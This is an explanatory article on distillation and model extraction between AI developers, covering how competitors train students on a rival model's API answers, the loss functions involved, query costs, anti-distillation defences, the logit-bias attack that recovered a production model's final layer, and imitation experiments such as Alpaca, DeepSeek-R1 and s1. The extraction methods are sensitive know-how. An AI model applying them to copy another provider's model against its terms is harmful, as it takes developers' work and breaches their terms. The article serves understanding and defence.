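# How rival AI developers can imitate one another's models through conversation

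## What a public interface gives away

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely use it on their own products, usually to make a small, cheap model behave like a large, expensive one, but the two models do not have to belong to the same company. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and the other frontier developers (companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the best available level) let outsiders put questions to their models. A competitor can therefore save the answers and train its own model on them.

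### How developers train a model and offer it

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, it estimates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. These estimates are called token probabilities. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The estimates depend on a very large set of numbers, the model's parameters or weights. Training means adjusting those numbers.

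Training usually starts with pretraining, according to a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous quantity of raw internet text and adjusts its parameters so that it predicts each next token a little better. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model on which the Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 system has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text.

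A model fresh from pretraining continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning changes that by training the model to reproduce good answers to a set of questions, using far less text than pretraining. The computation hardly differs from pretraining, but the text is far better and far more expensive to obtain. Guo and colleagues describe curating such examples as laborious and warn that errors in them can pass into the model's behaviour. Another company's model can write good answers on request, which makes it an obvious substitute for the people who would otherwise write them.

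Reinforcement learning dispenses with example answers. The model makes attempts at a task, some procedure scores them, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. For the mathematics and programming tasks on which Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the precursor of R1, the procedure was mostly a simple check: compare the final answer with the known one, or run the code against test cases. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and the weight of each attempt depended on how its score r compared with the rest of the group:

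advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four of the sixteen attempts are right and score 1, while the others score 0. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training adjusts the parameters to make the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Over the course of training, accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also wrote longer reasoning traces, or chains of thought, which are the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer. For qualities that no fixed rule can check, such as helpfulness, developers train a separate reward model to score the attempts.

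The developer can then publish the model's parameters for anyone to download and run, which makes it an open-weights model, or keep the model on its own servers and sell access. Most people use a hosted model through a chat application. Software reaches it through an API (application programming interface), which accepts questions and returns answers, and companies usually charge for this by the token. Cloud platforms offer the same access to their own business customers, and coding tools use it to read and change a programmer's files.

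All of these products take in text and return text, but they differ in what else they return. Some APIs have also returned the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. Google normally shows users a summary of its Gemini models' reasoning traces instead of the traces themselves, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). These limits don't apply to an open-weights model such as R1. Anyone who runs it can record every probability and every line of reasoning, and the developer has no account to suspend or traffic to inspect.

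### Teacher and student

Suppose someone asks a strong model, called the teacher, how long a train journey takes if the train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 17:05. The teacher answers that 14:40 to 16:40 is two hours and 16:40 to 17:05 is another 25 minutes, so the journey takes 2 hours and 25 minutes. A developer saves the question and answer as one training example. Supervised fine-tuning on that example adjusts a different model, called the student, so that when given the question it assigns a higher probability to each successive token of the saved answer.

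Training adjusts the student to reduce a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gave to the teacher's token. The penalty is about 2.3 if that probability was 0.1 and about 0.7 if it was 0.5. A single example, such as the one about the train journey, teaches the student almost nothing, but tens of thousands of varied examples can change how it handles questions that nobody asked the teacher.

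Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, write the procedure down in general form. Someone with a limited budget of queries sends N prompts x to a target model M and stores the pairs (x, M(x)). The student M′ is then whichever model, among those the person is able to train, makes the total penalty

Σ L(M′(x), M(x))

as small as possible over the stored pairs, where L measures how far the student's output is from the teacher's. The teacher's parameters appear nowhere in this expression, and neither does its training data. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey from 2026, has the same point in words: *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) defines the attacker's only requirement as the ability to send inputs and receive predictions.

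Where an interface supplies token probabilities, each example contains more information. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) illustrates this with an image classifier. The classifier may assign only a tiny probability to a photograph of a BMW being a garbage truck, but that is still many times higher than the probability it assigns to a carrot. A student model trained on all the probabilities, rather than only the label "BMW", also learns which mistakes are reasonable, and so something about how the teacher generalises.

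The simplest way to use a teacher is to copy its answers, but a distiller can also have it write practice tasks for reinforcement learning or grade the student's attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists both among the purposes for which competitors have queried its Claude models.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two measures of a successful copy, accuracy, where the copy performs as well as the original in some domain, and fidelity, where it gives the same output as the original on every input. For a general-purpose language model, accuracy amounts to capability, or how well the student performs the tasks people give it. A student that solves the train problem by counting minutes, where the teacher counted hours, has the capability without much fidelity. A company that wants a better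 product presumably cares about capability.

### Parameters, training data and abilities

Security researchers treat distillation as a form of model extraction, but they disagree on what that term covers. NIST uses it for attempts to learn a model's architecture and parameters. Google Threat Intelligence Group uses it interchangeably with "distillation attacks". Zhao and colleagues define it more broadly, to include recovering training data and stealing the hidden instructions that companies write for their models. A report of "model theft" can therefore refer to quite different losses. *JudgeStealer* (2026), a study of how to copy models that grade other models' work, makes a more useful distinction between extracting a model's functionality and extracting its internal components.

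Anyone who obtains all of a model's parameters has the model itself. An intruder might copy them from the company's servers, but extracting them through the API is much harder. Carlini and colleagues extracted one layer this way. Just before a language model produces its token probabilities, it summarizes the text as a list of h numbers, and a final matrix turns that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary may have 100,000 entries, while h is only a few thousand. At most h of the score lists from different prompts can be linearly independent, so collecting enough lists and counting the independent ones reveals h. Further algebra recovers the matrix, up to a transformation that can't be determined from the outputs. For two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, recovering the whole matrix cost less than $20 in queries, and the values of h were 1,024 and 2,048.

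OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to the attack. It was surprising that the attack recovered any parameters at all, but it recovered only a small part of the network, which cannot answer questions on its own. Zhao and colleagues consider complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters.

A public interface can also reveal some of a model's training data. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, got four commercial models to reproduce copyrighted text, in some cases nearly a whole book. Such text is other people's writing that the model memorised, so extracting it raises questions of copyright and privacy. It gives a rival some raw material, but none of the work that turned that material into a capable model.

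A company that imitates a rival's model through conversation copies the teacher model's behaviour, including how it breaks up a problem, what it treats as a good answer, and when it checks its work. The company doesn't obtain the teacher's parameters or training corpus. It needs its own pretrained model, strong enough to benefit from the teacher's answers, and its own training run sets the final parameters. The resulting network may differ from the teacher in size and design. Guarding the weights does not prevent this kind of imitation, because the imitator learns from the answers that the developer sells.

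### Permitted and unauthorised distillation

Anthropic and Google, which published the most prominent complaints about distillation in February 2026, both defended the technique. Anthropic calls it widely used and legitimate, noting that frontier developers distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into smaller models, which it released publicly. Google Threat Intelligence Group points out that Google Cloud offers distillation as a service, but objects to distillation from Gemini without permission, which breaches Google's terms.

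Developers also accept, and sometimes encourage, distillation by outsiders whose products do not compete with theirs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. For example, a retailer might use an approved service to train a small model that sorts customer complaints. A rival laboratory that trained a general-purpose assistant on answers from the same teacher would be engaged in unauthorised distillation, which means distilling another company's model against that company's terms of use.

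The two projects could use identical software and, for a while, nearly identical queries. They differ in who is asking, for what purpose and under which contract, none of which is visible in a single question and answer. A developer that wants to enforce its terms has to infer purpose from patterns across many requests.

The vocabulary for unauthorised distillation is loaded. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes it as intellectual property theft and Anthropic speaks of "attacks"; each company wrote its own terms of service and sells the access they govern. US officials prefer "adversarial distillation", which Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* uses in its account of NSTM-4, an April 2026 White House memorandum on the subject. A company's choice of words does not determine whether a breach of its terms also breaks the law.

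### From compression to dispute

The technique began as a way to save computing power. Hinton and colleagues named it "distillation" in 2015 and credited Rich Caruana's group with an earlier version. They trained ten speech-recognition models, then trained a single model that kept more than 80% of the accuracy gained by combining the ten.

A year later, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that simple prediction models could be copied using only query access. They trained models in their own accounts on the paid services of Amazon and BigML, as stand-ins for a victim's, and duplicated each with between 650 and 4,013 queries. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

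Language models made this kind of imitation cheap to apply to general conversation. In March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford built Alpaca by fine-tuning a small Meta model on 52,000 examples written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003, for less than $600 in all. They restricted Alpaca to academic research, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited using its model to develop competing ones.

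The public dispute began in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a direct competitor to OpenAI's o1. OpenAI said it was reviewing indications that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models" (Axios, *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output*, 2025). In a later revision of their paper on R1, Guo and colleagues wrote that the pretraining data for R1's base model consisted of ordinary web pages and e-books. They acknowledged that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models, but said they had not intentionally included such material in the final phase of pretraining.

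Their account covers pretraining and comes from the accused party, but the mechanism it describes is plausible. Once people post a model's answers on the open web, a rival's model can train on some of them even if its developer never queried the original model. This complicates provenance tests, which are used to determine whether one model derives from another or has trained on its outputs.

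## Why any model that answers questions can be imitated

The argument that every public model can be imitated begins with the premise that a useful answer contains information about how to do the task. Customers keep the answers they pay for, so a developer can buy answers and train a student model on them. If all of this is right, making a model more useful to its customers also makes it easier for competitors to copy, because a company cannot sell answers without also supplying the information in them. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) conclude more cautiously in *The Distillation Game* that richer outputs may help imitators as well as customers. Their caution seems justified, because some steps of the argument are much more secure than others.

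### What an answer reveals

Hinton and colleagues proposed treating a model's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs. They suspected that people's tendency to equate that knowledge with the numbers inside the model had held back research on distillation. On their view, each answer is one observed point on the mapping, and someone who collects enough points can fit a quite different network to them.

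Researchers tested this on images of handwritten digits. A small network made 146 errors on the test set after ordinary training. A network of the same size (the student) made only 74 when it also learned to match the probabilities of a larger network (the teacher), which made 67. The researchers then removed every picture of a 3 from the student's training material. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, once they had adjusted a single number that made it give that answer too rarely. Its ability to recognise 3s must have come from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

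A language model makes a prediction of this kind for every token it writes. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, write the data set that a competitor collects with B questions as

D = {(x₁, r₁), …, (x_B, r_B)}

where x is a question and r is the reply. Summed over all of D, the fine-tuning penalty, or loss, is

L_text = −Σ log p(y | c)

The sum runs over every token y in every saved reply. The context c is the question plus the part of the reply before y, and p is the student's probability.

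An older loss uses the teacher's own probabilities, q:

L_prob = −Σ Σₖ q(k | c) log p(k | c)

The inner sum runs over every token k in the vocabulary. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) sets out both losses for machine translation. Replacing the teacher's probabilities with 1 for the token it wrote and 0 for all the others turns L_prob into L_text. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation in translation, calls training on text "hard" distillation and training on probabilities "soft" distillation.

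Suppose a teacher model gives three possible next tokens the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A single sampled token shows only that this token was possible and probably not rare, and one time in ten it will be the least likely of the three. Someone who asks the same question 100 times might count 68, 22 and 10. The standard error of the first proportion is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 0.046, so an estimate that is off by five percentage points would be unremarkable. Reducing the standard error to 0.001 would take 210,000 samples. An interface that publishes token probabilities provides all three numbers in a single reply. If an interface always returns the most likely token, asking 100 times produces 100 identical answers and no estimate of the probabilities.

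Training on text nevertheless has the same target as training on probabilities. Suppose the student gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Its penalty under L_text is 0.69, 1.20 or 1.61, depending on which token the teacher produced. Weighted by how often the teacher produces each token, the average is 0.89, which equals the student's penalty under L_prob. Both losses are smallest, on average, when the student matches the teacher's probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, although training on sampled text makes progress toward them noisier.

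A competitor would rarely ask the same question 100 times. A reply of 2,000 tokens supplies one sample in each of 2,000 different contexts, so the student has to combine what it learns from similar contexts. Kim and Rush's results suggest that this can work very well. They saved only the best translation found by searching the teacher's likely outputs. In their German–English measurements, that translation accounted for an average of 1.3% of the teacher's total probability. Students trained on these translations still did better in English-to-German than students that matched the teacher's probabilities word by word, and about as well in Thai-to-English. These were small translation models, so the comparison may not carry over to a modern assistant, but it is evidence against the idea that withholding token probabilities is enough to prevent distillation.

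### Four uses of a teacher's output

The simplest way to learn from an answer is to copy it, which is what L_text trains the student to do. SODA, one of six methods that Liu, Zhao and colleagues compared, uses the same text in a more elaborate way. The trainer pairs the teacher's answer with the student's own answer to the same question and trains the student to prefer the teacher's. This concentrates the training on where the two models differ.

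On some tasks, a student model learns much more from a reasoning trace than from the answer alone. If the question is how long a train journey takes, the answer "2 hours and 25 minutes" covers only that journey, while the working shows a method that applies to any timetable. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) trained students on a teacher's replies with and without the working. Removing it cut their accuracy on competition mathematics from 67.8% to 31.4% but did not lower their programming scores, presumably because a finished program already contains most of its working.

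Competitors can still learn from a model whose provider hides its reasoning. Allouah and colleagues found that student models learned from the summaries that commercial models show in place of full reasoning traces. A competitor can also ask a model to reconstruct its reasoning. Anthropic describes requests that gave Claude a completed response and asked it to write out the reasoning behind that response step by step. The reconstruction is not guaranteed to match the calculation that produced the original answer, but it may still be good material for teaching a student model to solve similar problems.

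In grading, the teacher model marks the student model's attempts against a list of criteria, and the marks replace a reward model's scores in reinforcement learning. A mark out of ten contains far less information than an essay and doesn't show the student how the teacher would have written one, but it applies to the student's own work, including mistakes that would never appear in the teacher's answers. Grading also closely resembles an ordinary commercial service. OpenAI sells a Decisions API that turns text and images into structured answers, with up to 400 questions in one request, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*.

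A teacher can also write new practice tasks, such as a programming problem with tests that any correct solution must pass. The student then makes its own attempts and the tests score them. The student can attempt each task many times (DeepSeek-R1-Zero made 16 attempts per question in training), so a modest number of requests to the teacher can supply a lot of training. Anthropic describes tens of thousands of tasks as a typical goal. Because the tests do the scoring, the teacher's ability does not limit the student's. The student also never reproduces the teacher's prose, so anyone who later looks for a resemblance will probably find less of it.

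### Keeping the answers and paying for them

The least contestable part of the argument is that customers can keep the replies they buy. A customer's software must receive a reply before displaying or acting on it, and it can store whatever it receives. Terms of use can forbid customers to train on the text, but they do not make the text harder to save.

Providers choose how much of a model's work to show customers. OpenAI's Agents API, for example, can carry out a long task on OpenAI's own machines. Some customers might be satisfied with just a finished spreadsheet, but others will want to know how the agent produced it. In October 2026 OpenAI made it easier to retrieve the messages and tool calls from a single turn of an agent's work. This record helps customers find mistakes, but it also shows how to do the job.

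The price of collecting answers is easy to estimate. Suppose a competitor buys 16 million exchanges, which is roughly the total that Anthropic attributes to three Chinese companies together. Suppose also that each reply averages 2,000 tokens, a figure chosen for illustration. Then:

16 million replies × 2,000 tokens = 32 billion output tokens

32,000 million tokens × $15 per million = $480,000

OpenAI's *API Pricing* listed GPT-5.4 at $15 per million output tokens in mid-2026. Generating 32 billion output tokens would now cost $320,000 with GPT-6.1 Sol, at $10 per million; $640,000 with Claude Opus 5.5, at the $20 listed in Anthropic's *Pricing*; or $1.6 million with GPT-6 Astra, at the $50 listed on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page. Bulk processing can be cheaper. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* lists the batch rate for Claude Opus 5 at half the standard rate.

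At 500 tokens each and GPT-5.4's input price of $2.50 per million tokens, the questions add $20,000. The length of the replies matters far more. Long programming sessions could easily average 20,000 tokens, which would raise the cost of the replies from $480,000 to $4.8 million. These sums exclude the cost of training the student, but they are small by the standards of companies that train frontier models, and price alone seems unlikely to deter such a company.

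### Whether a student can learn from the answers

Text can contain all the information a student needs and still be too hard to learn from. The standard example is a puzzle called noisy parity. Someone chooses a secret set of positions in a string of ones and zeros. A final digit records whether the number of ones at those positions is odd, but this digit is occasionally flipped at random. Enough random examples determine the secret positions, but computer scientists widely believe that no efficient method can find them from the examples alone. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) point out in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* that even very simple language models can generate text of this kind. So there can be no general guarantee that a student will learn efficiently from random samples of a model's output.

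An API customer is in a stronger position, however, because they choose the questions. Anyone who can choose the string can solve the parity puzzle by changing one digit at a time, checking whether the answer changes, and repeating each trial to average out the noise. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) proves a much more general result, that a learner who chooses the beginning of a text and asks about its continuation can efficiently copy any language model of low rank. Low rank means, roughly, that a short list of numbers summarises everything about the text so far that affects what comes next.

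Golowich and colleagues proved a similar result under a condition closer to what researchers observe in real models. Their learning algorithm also uses token probabilities, and its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. A simplified version, applied to a tiny model that writes children's stories, produced a copy that could write readable sentences.

The theorem's proof requires that a longer list of numbers describe the model much more accurately. But in measurements of OLMo2-1b, a small open model, the error was roughly inversely proportional to the 0.1 power of the list's length, so halving the error requires a list about a thousand times as long. The proof is evidence that language models have a structure that a learner can exploit, but it doesn't show that anyone can copy a frontier model this way.

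The theory also leaves out the main advantage that real distillers have, which is a student model that can already read, write and reason to some extent. They only need to change how that model behaves on the tasks they care about, which should be much easier than learning the teacher's whole distribution over text from scratch.

Imitation can still fail. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) describes cases in which noise from very unlikely tokens swamped the useful part of the training signal, and others in which the teacher gave bad guidance because the student's way of reasoning was unfamiliar to it. The second problem is most relevant to grading and correction, where the teacher has to respond to text it would not have written. How well a developer can train a student on a model's answers therefore depends on the two models and the task, and only experiments can establish it.

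### Whether usefulness and exposure rise together

Allouah and colleagues turn the trade-off into a game. Let v(x, y) be the amount by which training on question x and answer y would improve a student. The provider may alter its model's answers to make them less valuable for training, but only within a budget, because customers will object if the answers change too much. The competitor then chooses how heavily to weight each answer it has collected, also within a budget. The provider tries to minimise the average v that the competitor can achieve. If v is fixed, the best move for each side has a simple form:

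released probability ∝ original probability × e^(−λv)

training weight ∝ released probability × e^(ηv)

The first line makes the most instructive answers rarer, and the second gives more weight to the ones that remain. The numbers λ and η measure how strongly each side intervenes, and a larger budget allows a larger value.

Suppose a model responds to some question with a full worked solution 70% of the time, a short correct answer 20% of the time and a vague one 10% of the time, and that v is 1 for the worked solution and 0 for the others. If the provider sets λ to 1, the shares become 46%, 36% and 18%. A competitor that sets η to 1 counts each worked solution about 2.7 times as heavily as the other answers, and so trains on exactly the original mixture. The provider's change gives customers noticeably worse answers, and its only effect on the competitor is that it has to collect more of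 them.

In this example, the provider is at a disadvantage because the answer that teaches a student the most is also the one customers want. But some features of the text may help a student without helping a reader, and the provider can remove those with little harm to anyone else. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports a method that sharply reduced students' accuracy on mathematics problems while the teacher's own performance stayed high. This result shows that a provider can make a model harder to imitate and still keep it useful, though whether the method works against a competitor that adapts to it is a question for experiments on defences.

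How easily a model can be imitated also depends on the model learning from it. *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information* (2025) defines a teacher classifier as distillable with respect to a given student if some method of distillation makes that student more accurate than training alone with label smoothing, a standard technique. If a teacher gives nearly the same probabilities for every picture of a dog, those probabilities add little information beyond the label "dog". The same reasoning applies more loosely to language models. A competitor whose model already matches the teacher at some task has little to gain from more of the teacher's answers, even if they are useful to others.

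*A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures* (2026) observes that ordinary distillation works when a model's outputs are a good enough summary of its competence, and proposes models designed so that they are not. The performance of these models would depend on an internal process that constrains each step in light of earlier ones, so a student that copied only the visible answers would be less capable and less stable. The paper stresses that it does not prove that distillation is impossible. The proposal's weakness is that a student does not need the teacher's internal process, only some process of its own that gives good answers to its users' questions.

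Among the models that companies sell today, the more useful ones tend to be easier to imitate, because detailed, correct and well-explained answers help both customers and imitators. Although this tendency has known exceptions and is weaker than people usually claim, it is strong enough to leave every developer with a problem.

### How exposure differs between developers

Hosted models differ in what they return besides text. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) compared several. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's API for the older GPT-4 returned the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, while GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude returned no probabilities. The sales channel also mattered, since Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, returned the top five for OpenAI models.

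Access to token probabilities can depend on a model's settings, even within a single family of models. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a developer reported that both models returned token probabilities with reasoning switched off. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, supports neither token probabilities nor operation without reasoning. Customers also cannot change its temperature, the setting that controls how much the model's choice of tokens varies.

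The table sets out the main differences. Each row names particular models, because companies do not treat all their models alike.

| Developer and models | Access | Token probabilities | Reasoning | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra | App, API, cloud platforms | None | Hidden or summarised | Closed |
| Google: Gemini | App, API, Google Cloud | Top 20 | Usually summarised | Closed |
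| Anthropic: Claude | App, API, cloud platforms | None | Hidden or summarised | Closed |
| Meta: Llama 3.3 | Download, hosting companies | All, for anyone running it | No separate trace | Open |
| xAI: Grok | App, API; download for some older models | All for downloaded models; hosted models vary | Varies by model | Grok-1 open, Grok 4 closed |
| DeepSeek: R1 | App, API, download | All, for anyone running it | Full trace | Open |
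| Alibaba: Qwen3-14B | Download, hosting companies | All, for anyone running it | Full trace when switched on | Open |

The Meta row describes a model from 2024, and Meta may treat later ones differently. The line between open and closed developers is also less clear than the last column might suggest, because OpenAI and Google publish the weights of some smaller models and Alibaba keeps some of its larger ones closed.

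All the closed models return text, which is enough for L_text, for grading and for writing practice tasks. A developer that withholds probabilities and reasoning makes each exchange less informative, so a competitor may need more exchanges or better-chosen questions, but it can still imitate the model.

If a developer releases a model's weights, a competitor can run the model it wants to imitate without the developer observing, limiting or charging for its use. The developer also can't fix a mistake by changing the interface, because existing copies keep working as before.

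Researchers often take advantage of this. Jiang used Qwen3-14B as the teacher to simulate a commercial service, and Liu, Zhao and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Neither Meta nor Alibaba had to take part, or even know. A competitor could do the same, which makes it hard to judge how common distillation is. Traffic records can reveal it only when the teacher runs on someone else's server, so complaints will come disproportionately from closed developers, however often open models are distilled.

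A competitor that wants an open model's abilities may not need distillation, because it can use the weights directly or train them further, subject to the licence. Distillation is still useful for moving an ability into a model of a different size or design. Also, if a developer distils a closed model and publishes the student's weights, others can learn from that student without sending any questions to the original teacher.

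### What text leaves behind

The 2024 attack by Carlini and colleagues marks one of the clear limits of imitation through conversation. It recovered a model's final matrix, and it worked because OpenAI and Google then let customers both see the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens (five in OpenAI's case) and add a bias to the score of any token. Legitimate users added biases to control the form of an answer.

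The researchers used the bias to lift four unlikely tokens at a time into the visible top five, next to one reference token. They compared each token with the reference token and corrected for the known bias to find the difference between their original scores. Working through the vocabulary this way gave them the complete list of scores for a prompt, and they repeated the process for other prompts. This took up to 20 million queries even for OpenAI's small ada model. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers recovered only the width of the final layer, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. They estimated that extracting the layer's full matrix would cost $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other, and did not attempt it.

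The API changes that OpenAI and Google made in response resembled measures that Carlini and colleagues had suggested. One suggestion was to stop customers from using the bias and seeing log-probabilities in the same request, since having both made the attack ten times cheaper. Hiding the probabilities would not have prevented the attack at the time, because an attacker could still use the bias to adjust a token's score until the token became the model's first choice, then infer the original score from the size of the adjustment.

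The attack has not led to anyone stealing a whole model through queries. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the layers before the last one, because the algebra that recovers the last layer does not work through the non-linear operations between layers. They also said that knowing the last layer had no immediate practical consequences, and left open whether such attacks would ever pose a greater threat than ordinary distillation.

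When a hosted model searches the web or runs a program, a customer may see the search terms, the commands and the results. A student model can learn from these when to search and what to look for, but its developer must still supply a search engine, a secure place to run programs, and enough computing capacity to serve its own customers.

A competitor can copy any single skill more easily than the breadth that comes from pretraining. The 32 billion tokens in the cost example are about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained the base model for R1, and they would be concentrated on whatever the competitor thought to ask about. That may be plenty to improve a capable student model's programming or mathematics, but it is a poor substitute for training on a large part of the internet. If no question touched on a minor language or an obscure branch of chemistry, the answers will add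 little to what the student learned about it in pretraining.

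## Controlled experiments on how much a student learns

In a controlled experiment, researchers choose the teacher, the student and the questions, test the student before and after training, and attribute the difference to the teacher's answers. Results improved sharply between 2023 and 2025, as students started out better and teachers began to supply long reasoning traces as well as answers.

### Style and ability in 2023

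In early 2023, small models such as Alpaca and Vicuna, which were trained on the output of OpenAI's models, seemed to have nearly caught up with them. Vicuna's developers reported that it had 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard, as judged by GPT-4, and many people in the technology industry concluded that closed models would soon have no advantage. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) recount these claims and test them by training imitations of ChatGPT.

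The researchers started from GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and two versions of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion. Their main data set combined about 50,000 conversations that people had posted on a website called ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection, and 10,000 exchanges from public Discord channels. All of this was already on the web, so they didn't have to send ChatGPT any questions to collect it. They trained the models on varying amounts of data, up to 150 million tokens.

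About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

However, training on these conversations did not improve the models' scores on standard tests of general knowledge, programming and factual question answering, and sometimes lowered them. On Natural Questions, a test of short factual answers, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%.

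The imitations had learned what a ChatGPT answer looks like. Before imitation training, LLaMA wrote a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did, and after training on 150 million tokens, in 81%. When ChatGPT answered the same question twice, its answers matched on this 83% of the time, so the imitation had almost nothing left to learn about when to use a list. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%. Asked how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another, one imitation wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong.

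A crowd worker with no background in machine learning would have had trouble noticing. Gudibande and colleagues had also removed programming questions from the comparison because crowd workers could not judge them reliably. This was reasonable, but it left out a subject in which people can often spot a wrong answer by running the code.

Imitation worked much better on a narrow target. The researchers had ChatGPT write about 6,000 trivia questions with short answers, in the style of the Natural Questions benchmark. Training on those raised the larger LLaMA's score from 20% to 27%, closing nearly two-thirds of the gap with ChatGPT. Format may explain some of the contrast with the broad data, since the test credits only exact matches and conversational training encourages long answers. Gudibande and colleagues suspected that the conversational style of the data clashed with the tests. That might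 explain why scores fell, but it doesn't explain why broad imitation also failed to improve programming.

Students improved steadily with larger base models but not with more imitation data. The researchers argued that a model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, which uses perhaps a thousand times as much text as fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to present that knowledge. Copying a teacher's answers that contain facts the student never learned may even train it to guess. The researchers concluded that a company with a large lead in pretraining had little to fear from imitation.

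They added the qualification that if two groups have equally capable base models, one can easily copy the other's behaviour without paying people to write examples. This matters more for frontier developers, since DeepSeek, with its 671-billion-parameter base model, is much closer to that situation than an academic group with a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. The experiment also used only supervised fine-tuning, on ordinary chat replies rather than long worked solutions.

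### What reasoning traces changed

*DeepSeek-R1* describes how DeepSeek made the six smaller models it released alongside R1. The company fine-tuned open Qwen and Llama models, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 800,000 samples generated with R1. It used no reinforcement learning on these students.

The clearest results come from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a set of 30 competition problems for strong high-school students. A Qwen student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, against 79.8% for R1. A closely related model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, scores only 26.7% without training on R1's outputs. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student scored 70.0%, slightly below the smaller Qwen student, so the scores depended on more than the size of the base model.

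The gains were uneven for the smallest student, which had 1.5 billion parameters. It scored 83.9% on a collection of competition mathematics problems, compared with 74.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. But it scored only 16.9% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, compared with GPT-4o's 32.9%, and it was also well behind on graduate-level science questions. A small model can apparently learn to work through a mathematics problem from a teacher's examples without becoming a good general assistant.

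DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could do as well by reinforcement learning alone. It trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science tasks. The table compares this model with the student that copied R1.

| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
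| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The comparison leaves out the cost of creating R1, a far larger model that had itself been trained with reinforcement learning. That cost matters a great deal to a company deciding how to train a small model from scratch, but a competitor that can query someone else's finished model does not pay it. DeepSeek's student models also had R1's complete reasoning to copy, whereas a company that queries a closed model today usually receives only a summary of its reasoning.

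In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that a strong student needs very few examples. They collected 59,029 difficult questions and recorded the reasoning and answers of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, whose API exposed its reasoning at the time. They discarded questions that two Qwen models could already solve, then picked 1,000 from 50 subject areas, favouring those with long reasoning traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

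The student's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, or from 8 problems to 15, and its score on graduate-level science rose from 49.0% to 56.6%. The researchers then lengthened the student's reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, which raised its AIME score to 17 problems, compared with the teacher's 18.

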